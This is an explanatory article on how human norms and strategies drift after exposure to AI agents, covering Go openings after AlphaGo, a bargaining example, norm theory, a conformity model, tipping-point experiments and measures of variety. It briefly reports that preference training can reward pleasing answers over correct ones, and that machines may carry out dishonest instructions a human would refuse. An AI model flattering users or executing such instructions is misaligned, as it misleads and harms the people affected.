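# How human norms and strategies drift after sustained exposure to AI agents

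## What it means for strategies and norms to drift

People who play against, bargain with or take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes adopt the systems' ways of acting, and they may pass these on to people who have never used one. The clearest case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Play usually starts in the corners, where professionals follow standard sequences, or joseki, that leave both sides in about equal positions. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, compared the joseki in professional games before and after February 2017, when an AI-powered Go program was first released to the public. One sequence that professionals had almost never played soon became the most common, making up nearly a fifth of the total.

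*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a novelty of this general kind from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A Go player can secure an opponent's corner at once by placing a stone deep inside it, three lines from each edge. Players had long thought this a poor choice early in the game because the textbook continuation gives the opponent strong stones facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early anyway but left out several of the textbook exchanges, so it won the territory and conceded less. By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game.

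This kind of borrowing was easy in Go. Professional games are recorded in full, and the programs give a probability of winning for every move. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), players already reviewed top players' tournament moves and discussed them with one another, and after AlphaGo they could examine the programs' choices as well.

For the same thing to happen in bargaining, an AI system would have to bargain in a way that people rarely do, and people would have to notice and have some reason to think it worked. They would then have to try it on other people, some of whom would have to take it up without ever dealing with the AI system, and the habit would have to last. These steps are much harder in bargaining. Most negotiations are private, and they have no agreed score, since a buyer who gets a low price today may lose the supplier's goodwill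 next year. The other party can also take offence.

### Strategies, tactics and drift

A strategy is a rule for choosing what to do across many situations, and a tactic is one move or device within it. In bargaining, starting high and conceding slowly is a strategy, while walking towards the door is a tactic. In Go, Choi and colleagues treat a single move as a tactical choice and a whole joseki as strategic knowledge, because each move in a joseki takes account of the opponent's reply. Within an entire game, though, a joseki is one device among many, and a player can borrow it without changing the rest of their play.

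An AI-originated tactic is one that people rarely or never used until an AI system displayed it. Much of what AI systems do fails this test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, found both joseki (standard corner sequences) that people already played and variations they had not known during its 40 days of training. Only the previously unknown variations would count as AI-originated tactics.

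Exposure means how much and for how long a person has dealt with AI systems, and what role those systems played, such as opponent, adviser, teacher or partner. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and machines act together, points out that labelling the same technology an assistant, adviser or manager can change its position in an interaction. Hours of use alone therefore describe exposure poorly.

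Drift here means a lasting change, caused by AI, in how common certain strategies or norms are in a human population. Unlike drift in biology, where a gene variant can become common in a small population by luck, this drift has a direction. Usually this would be towards what the systems do or reward, but Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, also expect some people to avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot's. To find out whether a change lasts, researchers can observe people again after a washout period, a spell without AI.

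Drift can be good, bad, neutral, or a mix of good and bad. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that professional Go players made better decisions after AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues found that the new joseki give the two players more even results, but that professionals now rely on fewer joseki. A new fashion in how negotiators lay out their offers might neither help nor harm anyone.

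### Five processes in one negotiation

Suppose a buyer for an engineering firm purchases used machines, and one large seller has begun to negotiate through an AI agent. The agent announces all its concessions in advance, which human sellers hardly ever do. The price of a £10,000 lathe will fall by £200 at each of four steps and then stop, whatever the buyer offers.

The buyer soon learns that raising her own offer early gains her nothing, so she waits for the fourth step. She has adjusted to an AI opponent, but she still haggles with human sellers as she always did, so her bargaining in general has not changed. People also often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be artificial, a recurrent pattern that Yasseri and colleagues describe as a "machine penalty". Rilla and colleagues use the term anticipatory spillover for cases in which people change their behaviour because they suspect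 that an AI system is present, whether or not they are right. How someone behaves towards a machine is thus weak evidence of how they will behave towards a person.

Now the buyer's firm gives her an AI agent, and she delegates the task to it. This agent also announces its steps in advance. The firm's correspondence shows the new tactic in every purchase, but the buyer may still bargain as before by telephone. Anyone who studied only the correspondence could wrongly conclude that her own behaviour had changed. Researchers who run online experiments already have this problem. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, a possible sign that a chatbot was helping them or answering for them. Delegation can also make dishonesty easier, according to evidence cited by Yasseri and colleagues, because a machine may carry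 out instructions that a human agent would refuse.

The buyer copies the AI's tactic when she starts to announce her own steps, saying that she will raise her offer by £100 three times and then stop. The seller's agent is now her demonstrator, the person or machine whose behaviour a learner observes and copies. But she might announce her steps only when she faces the agent, which cannot be offended.

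Carryover occurs when someone brings a habit from dealing with AI systems into an interaction with a human, such as a seller, where no AI system is involved. The habit need not be copied from the AI system, since someone who spends the day giving curt orders to a polite chatbot may become curt with colleagues. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, propose calling the carryover of such habits "norm leakage". They also allow for the opposite case, in which a user practises patience with a machine. The experiments they review mostly measure effects soon after contact with an AI system and do not establish how long these last. Yasseri and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to make way for each other. Steering assistance made the drivers less likely to return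 each other's concessions, and the effect persisted after the experimenters switched the assistance off.

Onward transmission begins when a colleague who has never negotiated with an AI system overhears the buyer, likes the result and announces his own steps the following week. The human seller on the call might do the same. Only onward transmission changes a population rather than a set of users. If the large seller scrapped its agent, the tactic could persist among people who didn't know where it came from. How far it spread would depend partly on transmission biases, which are regular tendencies in whom or what people copy, such as copying the successful or the majority.

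Even in Go, we can't tell from a sequence's growing popularity who learned it from whom. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that strong players usually review a game together afterward, so each match is also a chance to teach. But a professional with a Go program at home can learn the same sequence directly from the program.

### Why norms are harder to shift

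Suppose that people in the buyer's trade expect each side to answer a concession with one of its own. If she fixes her steps in advance and announces them to a human seller, she ignores whatever the seller gives up, and the seller may find this improper even if the final price is reasonable.

The seller is relying on a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a person prefers to follow a norm on condition that she holds two beliefs. The "empirical expectation" is that enough people in the group conform. The "normative expectation" is that enough of them expect her to conform and think she ought to, and in one version also that they may punish her if she does not. She may stop conforming when she loses these beliefs.

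The account separates norms from other regular behaviour. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is a habit because they would do it whatever they expected of their neighbours. People place the fork to the left of the plate because others do, and no one gains by departing from this, so it is a convention. Following a social norm typically goes against a person's immediate interest. Brennan and colleagues, whose rival definition the same entry describes, say that a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group shares an attitude and a significant proportion knows this. On either account, researchers cannot show that a norm exists just by counting how often people do something, and must also ask about expectations or attitudes.

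Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm works. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes how the players rank the outcomes.

| One player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
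|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no norm | second best | worst |
| Defect, no norm | best | third |
| Cooperate, with norm | best | worst |
| Defect, with norm | third | second best |

Without the norm, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. With it, she does best by matching the other player's choice. Mutual cooperation can then sustain itself, but so can mutual defection, and her choice depends on what she expects the other player to do.

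A norm is harder to shift than a strategy because the first person to break it meets people who still hold the old expectations. A better chess move works whatever others think of it, and the first player to find it gains the most. But even if the buyer's announced steps would save everyone an afternoon of haggling, she may lose the lathe because the seller thinks she bargains in bad faith. Waste alone does not end a norm. Bicchieri gives the example of corruption, which can survive even when it brings a society close to collapse.

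The contrast is a matter of degree, since reputation matters in games too. Beheim describes a Go move that had a respectable win rate and was growing in popularity until Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards. Baker and Fan similarly suggest that most players would have been ashamed to play a row of six stones close to the edge, as AlphaGo once did. But a player who ignores such opinions can still win the game, and everyone can see the result. AlphaGo Zero's joseki are popular because players think they work, so an account in *AI Finds A Way* uses the term loosely when it calls them the "new norms" of top-level competition.

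Yasseri and colleagues apply a similar distinction to research on AI. They argue that when behaviour persists after an encounter with a machine, this is evidence of an effect beyond that encounter, but that a stable social norm also requires shared expectations and reinforcement across many interactions. They consider the proposal by Gu and colleagues a possible mechanism, but say no one has yet established how long its effects last or how widely they spread socially. They call for studies that follow people from repeated use of AI into their later relationships and working routines. By this standard, an experiment in which participants are ruder to a stranger ten minutes after using a chatbot would demonstrate carryover but provide very little evidence about norms.

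Norms can still collapse quickly once expectations weaken. Bicchieri and Xiao tested what happens when the two kinds of expectation conflict, using a game in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. They told some participants both what earlier players had done and what earlier players thought one ought to do. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about what earlier players had done affected the choices. If the same holds in a trade or an office, AI systems could weaken a norm by changing what people see others do, while opinions of what is proper stay the same for a time.

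### The public goods game and the ultimatum game

Experiments on cooperation and fairness use two other games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of a private sum to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used groups of four, gave each player 100 tokens a round and multiplied the pot by 1.5, so a player gets back only 0.375 of each token they pay in. If all four pay in everything, each ends the round with 150 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the other three pay in everything ends with 212.5.

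In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Bicchieri and Chavez ran a version in which the proposer could choose $5 each, $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder, or a coin toss between the two. Most participants believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers chose the coin toss most often when responders knew about it and could see when a proposer had used it. When responders could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, proposers most often chose the $8 and $2 split.

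## What cultural transmission theory predicts

The buyer's habit of announcing her concessions might spread through her trade, or she might give it up within a month. Theories of cultural evolution try to explain why some of the habits, techniques and beliefs that people learn from one another become common while others disappear. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), and Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), described this process mathematically, partly by adapting models from population genetics.

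The theories rest on three processes. Variation means that people do the same thing in different ways. Some buyers haggle, for example, while others name a price and stick to it. Transmission occurs when one person passes a way of acting to another, by example or by teaching. Selection occurs when people adopt some ways of acting more readily than others. Chance and error matter too. For example, a colleague who overhears only part of a telephone call may copy a tactic incompletely.

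The comparison with genes is loose. Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, point out that in the mathematical models culture can adapt even if habits, unlike genes, do not come in separate units or arise by random mutation. Habits also travel by more routes than genes. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished learning from parents, from peers and from other members of the older generation. A habit that passes only from parent to child needs generations to spread, while one that passes between colleagues may spread in weeks. An AI system can show the same tactic to thousands of people in a day.

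### Whom and what people copy

Some transmission biases concern the content of a habit, and others its context, such as who has the habit and how many people share it. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use this division in *Machine culture* to describe how machines affect culture.

Beheim and colleagues looked for two of the context biases, copying the successful and copying what is popular, in 31,137 professional Go games from the decades before Go programs became strong. They studied Black's first move, which was usually either the "four-four" point, on the fourth line from both edges, or the neighbouring "three-four" point. In 1968 a young professional, Takemiya Masaki, began opening with the four-four, and over the next five years he won slightly more often than Black usually did. By 1977 players were opening with it in 78% of games. Meanwhile, players with White found better replies,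 the four-four began to win less often than the three-four, and its popularity fell for a time.

Beheim and colleagues then estimated what influenced individual players' choice of opening. An average professional opened with the four-four in about 53% of games. This rose to 59% if others had used the four-four in 60% of recent games, and to about 61% if it had also been winning ten percentage points more often than its rival. The youngest professionals, aged 14 to 18, followed other players' choices most closely, while Takemiya himself almost ignored them. Game records can't show why anyone chose a move, and some players may have discovered the four-four's merits on their own, but the pattern is what one would expect if professionals watched both popularity and results.

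People who copy successful others are more likely to adopt a tactic that came from AI when they can see its results, as they can in Go. But a buyer who didn't haggle sees only the price she paid, not the price she would have paid by haggling. A tactic may also work for an AI system for reasons that don't carry over to people. For example, a seller's AI agent can stick to a four-step procedure because it feels no awkwardness when a customer protests.

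People also copy those whom others respect, even without evidence that the habit they are copying works. Go Seigen's criticism was enough to make players abandon a move that had been winning. An AI system lacks this prestige until it gains some, as AlphaGo did by beating Lee Sedol, and someone who thinks of a chatbot as an office tool has little reason to imitate its manners. Prestige bias therefore tends to hinder the spread of a tactic that came from an AI at first, but helps it once a respected person adopts the tactic.

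Conformity, in the strict sense, means adopting the most common behaviour more often than its share of the population would predict. It hinders any rare tactic, including one that an AI has just introduced. The Go results show weaker copying than this. When the four-four became ten points more popular, an average player's use of it rose by only six points. Conformity is probably stronger in bargaining or conversation, where departing from custom can offend.

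AI systems might also create the appearance of a majority. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) placed participants in a simulated group discussion with several chatbots that urged them to donate money. Participants gave higher average ratings for conformity (4.97 against 3.27) and peer pressure when the chatbots shared their group identity than when the chatbots belonged to another group. They also thought donating was more common and more widely approved. Both conditions used chatbots, so the comparison does not show whether a group of people would have had more or less influence.

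Finally, people copy what is memorable or easy to grasp. Stories about threats spread easily, for example, as do things that provoke disgust. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite experiments by Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich in which a minority's way of doing something beat the majority's because it suited human thinking better. This preference can help or hinder the spread of a tactic from AI. "Come down by £200 four times, then stop" fits in a sentence, whereas a Go program's preference for a move may rest on thousands of positions that no player could hold in mind. Brinkmann and colleagues expect people to lose information that is too complex to learn unless someone reduces it to a rule. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) gives three conditions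 for a machine's discovery to last: it must be learnable, hard for people to find unaided and clearly advantageous.

### Machines as sources, teachers and filters

Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that machines now affect variation, transmission and selection at once, but they call their more specific expectations tentative conjectures.

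Machines add cultural variation by exploring on a scale that people cannot match. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, starting from the rules alone. Human players rely on what earlier players worked out, which keeps their search close to existing practice. A program that starts from the rules alone is not restricted in this way and may find solutions that have been called "culturally alien". Language models can also add variation by combining ideas that no single person would have encountered together, because they are trained on text from communities that seldom read one another's work.

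A chatbot transmits culture by storing what people know, as a book does, and by answering questions, as a teacher does. This should help knowledge survive, since people often forget or garble what they learn from others. But a chatbot can also strengthen biases in its training text, and it works poorly for languages and communities with little text in its training data. If everyone at a firm asks the same chatbot how to open a negotiation, the firm might lose some of its local ways of doing so.

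Recommendation systems select whose posts and products people see, and ranking systems often favour what is already popular, much as a conformist learner would. People also select the behaviour of machines. Developers commonly ask human raters to compare a chatbot's answers and then train it to produce more of the kind that raters prefer, which can reward pleasing answers over correct ones. This training may also remove a tactic that irritates raters before any user sees it.

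In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. They argue that the models are not intelligent agents in the making. A language model gives an incomplete but useful summary of an enormous body of text, much as a price summarises the knowledge of many buyers and sellers while leaving out most of the detail. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind.

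If this is right and the seller's agent runs on a language model, its announced concessions reproduce a tactic that some negotiator once described, not one the agent invented. Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which develops the same position, explains that developers train a statistical model for good average performance, which means accepting worse results in unusual cases in return for better ones in common cases. Someone following such a model's advice would therefore tend towards the standard move. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether the overall effect will be a more uniform culture, since people could also use models to bring different perspectives into contact.

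The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo with language models, "which primarily learn to reproduce human cultural output". *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that systems like AlphaGo learn from tasks with a clear measure of success and guide people towards strategies that perform well, while chatbots learn from the probabilities of human language. Self-play systems such as AlphaGo can thus supply new tactics, while chatbots may mainly change how common existing tactics are.

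The division is between training methods, not products, and it has become less clear. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and a model trained this way can find solutions that nobody wrote down. A small test in Bin Tareaf (2026), *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, shows the difference this can make. Models played the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 points, with the rules changed so that rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points instead of none. A responder who wants points should now reject anything below 40. The only model in the set with special training in reasoning did almost exactly this. Another model rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it fewer points than rejecting them would have. Its cutoff was roughly the one people use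 in the ordinary game, so it seems to have reproduced a human habit that no longer made sense under the new rules.

Even a model that passes on a familiar behaviour, such as cooperation, can show it much more or less often than people do. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf found that nine of twelve models cooperated more than 80% of the time and two almost never did, whereas people across many studies cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds. Someone who dealt mainly with one of the cooperative models would see far more cooperation than people normally show, and might revise their expectations. Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article with Farrell, has since joined Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan in describing AI agents as a "partly alien" presence in social life whose effects cannot be inferred from how well the agents imitate people.

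### A model of conformity and copying from AI

A small model makes it easier to see how these forces combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no data. Suppose that a share *p* of the people in a trade use a new tactic. In each round, people compare notes and some of them switch, so that

change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)[*b* + *D*(2*p* − 1)] + *m*(1 − *p*)

The first part of the equation describes people copying one another. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how often users and non-users meet. It is zero when nobody or everybody uses the tactic, and largest when the trade is evenly split. The payoff advantage, *b*, measures how strongly the tactic's better results lead others to copy it. *D* is the strength of conformity, and the term *D*(2*p* − 1) rises from −*D* when nobody uses the tactic to +*D* when everyone does. It is zero when half do, so conformity hinders the tactic while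 a minority use it and helps it spread once a majority do. In the second part, *m* is the share of non-users who take up the tactic directly from AI in each round.

Suppose *b* = 0.1, *D* = 0.3 and *m* = 0, so that AI has no influence. While the tactic is very rare, the bracket is about 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so more people drop the tactic than pick it up. The bracket reaches zero when *p* is one-third. The tactic dies out if *p* is below this barrier, even though it gives better results than the old one, and spreads to everyone if *p* is above it.

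If 1% of non-users learn the tactic from AI in each round (*m* = 0.01), the share of users climbs from zero to about 6% and stops. At that level, just under 1% of the trade takes up the tactic from AI each round, and the same number give it up under pressure from the rest. If the AI disappeared, the group of users would shrink by about 15% in the first round and eventually vanish. Someone who surveyed the trade while the AI was still available would find a steady group of users and might wrongly conclude that the tactic would last without it.

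How much copying from AI would it take to prevent the stall? The share stalls wherever the two parts of the equation cancel out. Setting the change to zero and dividing by 1 − *p* gives

2*Dp*² − (*D* − *b*)*p* + *m* = 0

This quadratic has a solution only if *m* is no larger than (*D* − *b*)²/(8*D*), which here is 0.04/2.4, or about 0.017. If *m* is larger, the share does not level off before it passes one-third. After that, people sustain the tactic by copying one another, even without the AI.

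| Non-users who copy the AI each round | While the AI is available | If the AI is then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nobody starts | no change |
| 1% | the share settles near 6% | the tactic dies out |
| 2% | the share passes one-third after about 60 rounds | the tactic survives if the share has passed one-third |
| 3% | the share passes one-third after about 23 rounds | the tactic survives if the share has passed one-third |

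Doubling the rate of copying from 1% to 2% thus turns a small, temporary effect into a complete and permanent one. At 2%, the share rises slowly near one-sixth because the two forces nearly balance there. Researchers who followed this trade for 30 rounds would see a modest rise and could easily miss the complete change that comes later.

The barrier exists only because conformity (*D*) outweighs the payoff advantage (*b*). If *b* stays at 0.1 and *D* falls to 0.05, the bracket is positive from the start, and a single user can start the tactic spreading. Competitive games are probably closer to this case, while social norms, which people may enforce, are probably closer to the case with a barrier.

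The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that everyone is alike and can meet anyone else, whereas a single firm might pass its own barrier while the rest of the trade stays below it. It also keeps the payoff advantage fixed. In Go, the advantage of the four-four shrank as those playing White learned to answer it, and sellers might learn to exploit buyers who announce their steps. Finally, the model assumes that people respond to the actual number of others using the tactic, rather than the number they believe are using it.

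### Experiments with committed minorities

The barrier in the model above equals one-half minus half the ratio of *b* to *D*. In economics, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) derives and tests a tipping threshold of the same form, with the benefit of changing in place of *b* and the maximum penalty for failing to conform in place of *D*. The experiment put 1,020 participants into 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. In each round, participants met in pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone at first earned more from blue, and a participant whose choice differed from the partner's paid a penalty, which was heavier when more of the society chose the other colour. Payoffs then changed, one person at a time, until everyone would have gained from a move to green.

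Andreoni and colleagues' theory predicted that societies would switch if the threshold was below about 35% and stay with blue if it was higher, which was correct for 96% of them. They also let some participants set the penalties, and those participants set them too high, which kept the harmful norm alive. The theory includes people who go first because they expect others to follow, so a society can sometimes cross the threshold without outside help. The illustrative model has no such people, so it may overstate how hard change is.

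*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a different kind of experiment, in which some people refused to conform at all. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, people working for them, who always proposed a different name.

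In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most participants adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and in one pair of groups one more confederate made the difference. Centola and colleagues don't regard 25% as universal. In their theoretical model, the threshold depends on how many past encounters people take into account, and Guilbeault and colleagues note that researchers still debate how to measure such thresholds.

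The 25% and the illustrative model's one-third are not estimates of the same quantity. The one-third counts all users of a tactic, any of whom may give it up, while the 25% counts only people who never will. The new name for a face also had no advantage over the old one. With *b* at zero, the illustrative model would put the barrier at half of the population, so refusing to give way appears to have roughly halved the number required. (That 6% turns up in both the experiment and the model is a coincidence.)

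An AI agent could act as such a minority if it kept to one tactic whatever people did, as the large seller's agent does. But Centola's participants had no reason to think they were dealing with machines, and people who suspect they are may not feel the same pressure to conform. The experiment also concerned a convention, the name given to a face, and since nobody thinks a face ought to have a particular name, nobody would have felt that the confederates were behaving badly.

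### Conventions in populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played without people. In groups of 24, copies of a language model met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger population. The groups still converged on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds.

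Groups of agents converged on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a game with only the letters Q and M. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulated as agents met others with their own histories. The researchers then added agents that never changed their choice. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used.

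Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, replied that every model they asked answered that it was facing a single partner. An agent that stuck to the first name that worked with one partner would have prevented the group from agreeing. They also argued that agents following a remembered script would not have given way to a minority that kept using a different name.

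Bin Tareaf's experiments support part of each side's case. In his version of the game, models tended to agree quickly because they already leaned towards the same names. When he gave each agent the list in its own random order, seven of eight models still reached agreement every time but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, which suggests some real negotiation. Stubborn minorities of 20% to 40% overturned the convention in seven models, but 40% was not enough in two others. These figures are not a reliable forecast for people, because the same models matched human behaviour poorly in most other games, and just reordering two options could greatly change what they did.

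Neither Centola's experiment, which included no AI, nor Flint Ashery's, which included no people, shows how people behave with AI agents or with one another afterwards. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer, using mixed groups of people and language-model agents that played repeated description games. When there were few agents, they adapted to the human way of describing things and helped the group agree. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement became unstable. When there were many agents, the group agreed again, but on the agents' expressions. People at first resisted wording they thought was AI-generated, but accepted it as it became more like what the group already used.

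This is the best evidence here that conformity can lead people to adopt AI agents' conventions, though only when agents are a large part of the group. It also suggests that chatbots may not behave like a committed minority, because the agents did most of the adapting when they were outnumbered. An agent with fixed instructions might not have adapted. The outcome was again a convention of wording, and people's agreement with agents in their group does not show carryover once the agents are gone.

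### Predictions for games, chatbots and norms

If the theory is right, tactics that originate with AI should spread fastest where results are public and custom has little influence. They should persist after people stop using the AI system that displayed them, and people who never used it should learn them from others. Professional games are the obvious place to look for this. New tactics should come mainly from systems that learned by trial and error against a clear measure of success. Where people deal mostly with chatbots, familiar phrases, arguments and offers should become more or less common, but few new ones should appear.

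Under the conformity model, light or brief exposure to AI agents should have small effects on norms that fade after a washout period, especially if most of a person's colleagues and friends keep to the old norms. Heavier exposure should have little effect for a long time and then a large one, appearing first in firms or circles of friends where many members use the same system. If effects instead grew in proportion to hours of use, that would be evidence against the model.

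The theory also predicts that people will be slower to copy a tactic from a source they know is artificial than from a respected colleague, and that an agent that never adapts will influence a group more than one that adjusts to its users. The hardest prediction to test concerns what happens after the AI is gone, because researchers would have to remove the system, wait, and then observe how people deal with others who never used it.

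## Records of professional Go, chess and poker

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, by having it play against itself. For some opening rolls, it chose a safer move than most experts did, and Tesauro reported in 1995 that tournament players had largely switched to the program's choice.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in Go, where researchers can follow it move by move. The main studies seem to disagree, mostly because they counted different things. Between them, they report better and more original play, a sharp loss of variety, a disturbance that ended within a few years, and a change that began well before AlphaGo.

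### Better moves and newer moves

Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths examined 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021 for *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, chose a move and estimated the win probability of that move and the player's. The player's score is 100 minus the percentage points of win probability lost by not playing KataGo's move. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player scores 97.

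After allowing for differences between players, scores in professional Go hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then climbed steeply. ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback* puts the typical yearly score, relative to a baseline near zero, between −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016 and above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. The increase is less than one percentage point of win probability per move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so small gains can add up.

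KataGo's ratings are hard to interpret because professionals now train with KataGo and similar programs, and could score higher just by making the kinds of moves these programs rate highly. But such ratings are also related to who wins games between people. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, an earlier paper by Shin and two other researchers, winners gave up an average of 3.43 percentage points of win probability per move and losers 3.88.

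Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. This move came before move 10 in more than half of games, and by move 21 in 99% of them. The first new move tends to come later as the archive grows, since there are more old games to repeat, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

ZME Science reports that 63% of games showed novel strategies in 2015 and 88% in 2018. These percentages must use a narrower definition of novelty, because almost every game contains a new sequence by move 21. The timing of the first new move is therefore clearer evidence than the percentages.

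New moves also improved more than other moves did. Before AI, the move that first made a game differ from earlier ones scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. After AI, other moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and new ones 1.11 points higher, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points. Novelty and quality rose together, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

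The researchers tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. So did moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. The rise in novelty also hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the archive, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that repeating one of those sequences would not count as novel.

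Removing the moves that match KataGo's is a limited test, because players may have learned some of the remaining moves from a machine too. Go programs usually show several good moves, and different programs can recommend different ones. The improvement between moves 21 and 50 is harder to attribute to memory, because by then nearly every position is new and players have to apply what they have learned.

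### Measuring variety and change

The other Go studies count how often players choose each option. They need one measure of how varied play is within a year and another of how much play differs between years.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to see whether a few firms dominate a market, measures concentration. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ*p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of games in which players choose option *i*. The index is the chance that two games picked at random, with replacement, use the same option. It equals 1 if everyone chooses the same option and gets close to 0 if players spread their choices over many options.

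Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, turn the shares into an effective number of options. An effective number of 20 means that play is as varied as it would be if players chose among 20 options equally often. The formula is

*D* = (Σ*p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The order, *q*, sets how much weight common options receive. With *q* = 0, the formula counts the options that anyone uses, however rarely. With *q* = 2, it gives 1 divided by the HHI. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but as *q* approaches 1 its value approaches exp(−Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), the exponential of Shannon entropy. This limit gives rare options more weight than the HHI does.

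Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two sets of shares, such as those of successive years. One first averages the two sets, then measures how far each is from the average, and takes the mean of the two distances. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets and *M* is their average,

JSD = ½ Σ*P*ᵢ log₂(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σ*Q*ᵢ log₂(*Q*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and ranges from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they share no options.

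Suppose players choose among three moves with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a year later the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The average of the old and new shares is 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. The old shares are about 0.117 bits from this average and the new ones about 0.096, so the divergence, which is the mean of these two distances, is about 0.106 bits. The HHI falls from 0.46 to 0.34 because play has become more even.

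| | Old shares | Partial shift | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the three moves | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
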